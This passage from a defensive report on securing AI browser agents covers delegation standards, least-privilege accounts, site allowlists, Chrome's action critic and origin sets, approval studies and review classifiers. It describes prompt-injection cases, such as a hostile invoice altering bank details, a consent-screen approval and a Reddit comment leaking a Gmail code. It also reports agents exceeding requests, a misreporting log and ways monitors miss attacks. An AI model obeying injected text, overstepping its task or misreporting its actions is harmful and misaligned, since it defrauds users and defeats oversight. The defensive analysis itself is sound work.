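A supplier would learn more from a token that identifies both the user and the software acting for her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, already provides for this. It distinguishes impersonation, in which an application becomes indistinguishable from the user, from delegation, in which the token identifies both. With delegation, the supplier's records could show that the invoice agent deleted the file on the bookkeeper's behalf, but not whether a hostile invoice had prompted the deletion. The standard predates current AI agents and leaves each service to decide who may act for whom.

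Several proposals adapt this idea to AI agents, with different levels of official support:

- South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed separate digital credentials for the user, the agent and the delegation that connects them. The third would state what the agent may do, so that a service could check the user's consent and the limits together. This is a research proposal.
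- *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents* (2025) would have the consent screen name the particular agent and would require the agent to prove its identity before receiving a token. Its authors submitted it to the IETF as individuals. Anyone can submit such a draft, and publication does not mean that the IETF endorses it.
- The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper finds that existing standards work reasonably well for an agent within one organization, but less well when agents cross organizations or pass tasks to other agents. It is a discussion paper and sets no requirements.
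- NIST's cybersecurity center released a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in February 2026 and asked for comments. It proposes a project to show how organizations could apply existing standards, which is an early step and not a rule.

The basic parts exist, but a supplier cannot yet adopt one standard for AI agents and expect every provider to follow it. In the meantime, large software companies can make private agreements. Small suppliers probably have to wait until the companies that build their portals add support.

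## What protects the account once the agent is signed in?

Keeping the password away from the model does not limit what the agent can do after login. The remaining protections limit what the signed-in session can do, which sites the agent can visit and how long it stays signed in, and they require approval for certain actions.

### Accounts with few permissions

The most dependable limit is one the service enforces, such as the view-only supplier login described earlier. The supplier's server rejects any edit from that login, whether the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instruction on a page.

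Companies that manage their employees' browsers with Chrome Enterprise get a weaker version of this limit. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) explains that the agent inherits the employee's access, so it can't open or export data that the employee can't. One of his examples is an agent that logs in to several billing platforms and reconciles the invoices. But the employee may have more access than the task requires. A bookkeeper who can change suppliers' bank details gives that power to an agent that only needs to record invoices.

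An agent with broad permissions can also grant them to an attacker. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) examines attacks in which text on a page leads a browser agent to authorize access that the user's task never mentioned. The agent clicks the approval button on a consent screen that no person sees. In the accounting software, this could give an attacker's application an access token that works long after the agent has signed out. The paper proposes that the service's own server check the access requested against what the task covers. This check requires no change to the model, but each service would have to add it.

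### Allowed sites and short sessions

A developer or employer can restrict an agent to certain websites. For tasks that need the internet, OpenAI recommends network rules that admit only the sites the task requires. *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy that OpenAI applies to its own coding agent. Codex can reach expected destinations, but the network blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Administrators of Claude in Chrome can set lists of allowed and blocked sites for a whole team.

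The invoice agent's list would contain the twelve portals and the accounting software. If an invoice directed the agent to a fake portal, the network would refuse the connection. The agent also couldn't paste the firm's prices into an attacker's website. But a malicious invoice could still lead the agent to change a supplier's bank details, because that requires only the invoice and the accounting software, and the list allows access to both.

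Permission for a whole site can also be too broad. Users of Claude in Chrome can choose to always allow actions on a site. Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. That last check should catch the consent-screen attack. For everything else, Anthropic warns that Claude may take unintended actions anywhere on the site.

Short sessions help most against a stolen cookie. They also help if the agent opens a hostile page during another task, because it will no longer be signed in to the accounting software. They do little against an instruction in the invoice itself, since the agent has to be signed in while it reads the invoice, and changing a bank account number takes seconds. The bookkeeper also has to log in more often.

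### Chrome's action checker

Google designed the agent in Chrome on the assumption that the model planning its actions will always be vulnerable to prompt injection, because that model has to read web pages (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Google therefore added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each proposed action before Chrome carries it out.

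The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the unfiltered content of the page. It checks only whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If not, it vetoes the action and gives the planner feedback for making a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks for November's invoices, and a hidden instruction leads the planner to try to change the contact email in the account settings. The critic never reads the instruction, so it can't be influenced by it. It sees only a request to change an email address during a task about downloading invoices, which should be easy to reject.

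The critic's limited view can also cause it to miss an attack. Recording an invoice may legitimately include entering the supplier's bank account number. If an attacker has altered the number in the PDF, a model that hasn't seen the PDF or the supplier's earlier invoices can't tell the proposed action from the correct one. Parker claims only that a page cannot poison the critic directly. He doesn't list what the metadata contains. If it includes text written by the planner, a hijacked planner might still mislead the critic.

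### Chrome's origin sets

Chrome's second structural limit concerns websites, or more exactly origins, the units that the same-origin policy keeps apart. As described earlier, an agent can defeat that policy by reading data on one site and typing it into another. Google's design restores some of the separation by keeping two sets for each session:

- Read-only origins are sites whose content the model may see.
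- Read-writable origins are sites where the agent may also click and type.

A gating function, which doesn't see web content either, decides which sites are relevant to the task. The planner can propose a new site but can't add it without approval. If a page embeds a frame from a site outside the sets, such as an advertisement, Chrome doesn't show that frame to the model. Data from the permitted sites can go only to sites in the read-writable set.

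An agent could also send an attacker data, such as a bank balance, just by adding it to the end of a web address and opening the page. Chrome therefore applies a fixed rule that restricts model-generated addresses to known, public ones.

The full design should have stopped Brave's attack on Comet, in which a Reddit comment led the assistant to fetch a one-time code from Gmail and post it as a reply. The user had asked only for a summary of the discussion, so Reddit would have been read-only and the assistant could not have posted there. Gmail and the user's Perplexity account page would have been in neither set, so the assistant could not have read the code.

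The invoice task benefits less because all 13 sites would be read-writable. The agent has to click in the portals to download invoices and type in the accounting software to record them. The sets would keep the agent away from the owner's bank and email, but would not stop it from changing a supplier's record or typing one supplier's prices into another supplier's contact form.

Parker wrote in December 2025 that the initial version of these limits tracked only the read-writable set, because the right balance was hard to find before Google saw how the limits affected users' tasks. That version restricted where the agent could act but had no separate category of sites that the agent could only read. In descriptions from August 2026, Google says the agent keeps to sites relevant to its task but doesn't mention the two sets, so it is unclear whether Google has added the read-only set.

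Chrome also scans each page for prompt injection and asks for confirmation before some actions, which Google says should include sending messages, modifying data and submitting web forms. The agent may ask the user to take over for financial transactions, terms of service and new accounts. Google tests these defenses with automatically generated malicious sites and offers researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches, but neither Parker nor Berschadski says how often attacks succeed.

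Recording an invoice means modifying data and submitting a form. A monthly run with a dozen invoices could therefore produce a dozen or more requests, nearly all for harmless actions.

### Do people notice what they approve?

A confirmation protects the account only if the person reads each request and refuses the bad ones. The largest test so far, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), suggests that people often don't. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and partway through each session replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

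Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. They may also have been less careful than they would have been with their own files, because they were working in an environment set up for the study.

Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, which makes the figure weaker evidence of careless approval than it seems. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, described below, approves about 99 percent of what it reviews. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, so they seem willing to object when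 asked to approve the work as a whole.

People did better in a study of everyday tasks, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant as it performed 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of giving permission.

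| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Share approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model approves some actions and refers the rest to the user | 10 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Asking people for approval less often did not make them more careful. In the second design, the model asked users about all seven actions they had not requested and only three legitimate ones, yet they still approved nearly half of the seven. In the third, users chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Users felt equally in control in all three designs.

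None of Yan's seven actions was an attack, and some were arguably helpful. Among people who were asked to approve each action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent let it post publicly that the user was traveling. The simulation involved no real money or accounts. It shows that people regularly approve things they didn't ask for, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would approve a theft.

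The wording of the requests may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Yan's participants read a plain description of each action, including the amount or recipient, while Claude Code's users often see a technical command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of incidents with agents and files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a request that didn't make its effects clear. The bookkeeper would have a better chance of catching a harmful change if the request read "Replace this supplier's bank account number" rather than "Click Save". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should also show whether the user could undo the action, and warn more strongly when recovery would be difficult.

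A better-worded confirmation request doesn't help if the agent never makes it. *Mind the Web* (2025) points out that the risk of many actions depends on context, so an attacker can often make a harmful step look like a routine part of the task. An agent is more likely to ask before an obviously critical action, such as turning on the camera. It could treat changing a bank account number in a supplier's record as either routine or critical.

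### Confirmations that people switch off

Many users turn off some or all permission requests. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 incidents involved automatically approved actions. Some of the users in those incidents had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. The incident reports don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

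Each "always allow" also lasts beyond the situation that prompted it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked and 16 let users limit its scope. It argues that an agent's scope tends to widen with every "always allow" and that no product has a principled way to narrow it again. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers who want software to learn from past approvals that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue and is not by itself evidence that the user wants the same decision next time.

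Developers can switch off confirmations for all their users at once. Steel's sample code, for example, automatically acknowledges every safety check from OpenAI's API. In the Python and TypeScript versions, a developer can change this with a single setting, but the checks then cause an error, so the developer still has to build a way to show each check to a person and wait for the answer. In the Go and Rust versions, the developer has to replace the code that approves the checks.

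Nobody has published a count of how many developers leave this default in place, but the example shows how developers can lose a safeguard without choosing to remove it. An invoice agent built on this code would work normally in testing, and the only sign of a problem might be a log entry showing that the agent had approved its own safety check.

When Anthropic's screenshot scans find a possible injection, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic lets developers opt out, partly because this check may not suit an agent with no human in the loop. Developers are more tempted to opt out for unattended agents, but these agents need the protection most because nobody is watching for odd behavior.

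### Watching the agent and checking its records

A user can also watch the agent and step in. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as preselected options and misleading questions. Agents often missed the manipulation, and even when they noticed it, they tended to put finishing the task first. Human supervision helped agents avoid more of the manipulation, but it tired the supervisors and narrowed their attention, so they missed some of what the agent did.

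Most users won't watch the agent for long. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used a computer-use agent, and most wanted to leave it running and review the result later. To do that, users need a record of what the agent did. Chrome's agent keeps a work log of its steps, and the browser history marks the pages the agent visited. Claude in Chrome keeps a history of permissions.

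Records help a firm find out what happened and reverse it in time, though they can't block an action. If the bookkeeper checks all changes to suppliers' bank details before the weekly payment run, she can catch a fraudulent change before the firm loses money. She should use the accounting software's own records, because the agent's log may be incomplete or wrong.

In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to add a pizza to an online cart. According to one log, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed this, but the cart contained two. On a harder task, comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Participants found the logs long and repetitive.

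The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who missed one with the old display. Each study had only 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the results are a reason to doubt that a neater log would make the bookkeeper's review much more reliable.

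### Automatic review of approvals

Because people review requests poorly when there are so many, providers have begun using models to review them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the auto-mode classifier, like Chrome's critic, is deliberately given limited information. It receives the user's messages and the actions Claude requests, but not Claude's explanations or the content Claude has read. Hostile text in a file therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and Claude's explanations can't influence its decisions.

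Anthropic acknowledges the same weakness the altered invoice would exploit in Chrome. If the user never named an item, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found it in a legitimate source or made it up.

In Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent, of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. Adding human review would have raised the total only to 943, because testers stopped just 6 commands that the classifier had allowed. However, these commands were obviously dangerous, which made them the easiest kind for a classifier to recognize.

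The classifier did less well on subtler cases. In March 2026, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far while trying to help, and it missed 17 percent of them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Similarly, it might treat an instruction to "update the supplier records" as permission to change a supplier's bank account number.

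Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier with artificial attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That is reasonable if the person examines each change carefully, but Anthropic's own experiment shows that people rarely do so once approving becomes routine.

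Automatic review has nevertheless spread from coding to browsing. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that a classifier would check each browser action against the user's request, so the user no longer had to approve every one. In October, Anthropic said it would make this the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

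OpenAI has been slower to do this for computer use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that decides when Codex may act outside its protected environment. With this reviewer, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often. But OpenAI does not let the reviewer approve access to applications that Codex operates through computer use, so those requests still go to the user.

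A reviewer that asks the user about an action protects the account only if the user refuses. In Yan's study, the model identified every unrequested action, but the protection was lost when people approved them. Anthropic's classifier usually blocks the action instead, and Claude then looks for a safer way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, it ends the run. An unattended invoice run would then stop halfway, which is inconvenient but much less harmful than a diverted payment.

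### What a compromise costs on average

A simple calculation shows how these protections compare:

expected loss = runs × share that meet a hostile page × attack success rate × loss per compromise

Suppose a company operates invoice agents for many customers and carries out 10,000 runs. If one run in 1,000 encounters a hostile page, the company faces 10 attacks. If 1 percent of those attacks succeed, it can expect 0.1 compromises. These numbers and the loss figures that follow are illustrative.

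If a compromised agent could divert a $20,000 payment, the expected loss is $2,000, or 20 cents per run. If the agent has a read-only account instead, the worst outcome is a leak of prices that costs the customer $500. The expected loss falls to $50, even though attacks succeed just as often.

If people caught only 13.6 percent of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's coding experiment, human approval would reduce the expected loss with the full account only from $2,000 to about $1,730. A classifier that caught 89 percent would reduce it to $220. Both catch rates come from coding, so they may not apply to a browser, and an attacker would try to make harmful actions look legitimate.

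The calculation uses a fixed attack success rate, but better attacks can raise that rate sharply. The 1.4 percent rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 with safeguards came from a test in November 2025. By August 2026, none of the attacks in that test succeeded against newer models, so Anthropic retired it and had professional testers write stronger attacks. When Anthropic tested the same Opus 4.5 against these, they succeeded 16.7 percent of the time with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025 and 17.6 percent without them. Safeguards that had looked effective in the first test now made little difference, though the two tests also differed in other ways, including how Anthropic judged success.

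| Account | Attack success rate | Expected compromises in 10,000 runs | Loss per compromise | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 1% | 0.1 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Read-only | 1% | 0.1 | $500 | $50 |
| Full access | 16.7% | 1.67 | $20,000 | $33,400 |
| Read-only | 16.7% | 1.67 | $500 | $835 |

Attackers can raise the other factors as well. Once they learn that a company's agents read invoices, they can send malicious ones, and far more than one run in 1,000 will involve an attack. They will also prefer customers who make large payments. The factors therefore tend to rise together, so multiplying their past averages will underestimate the loss.

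A read-only account prevents the agent from changing anything in it, however persuasive an attacker's invoice is. The agent needs write access to the accounting software, but the firm may be able to limit it to creating draft invoices and require a person to make any change to a supplier's bank details. A successful attack would then produce a bad draft, which does little harm as long as somebody compares the amount with the order before paying.
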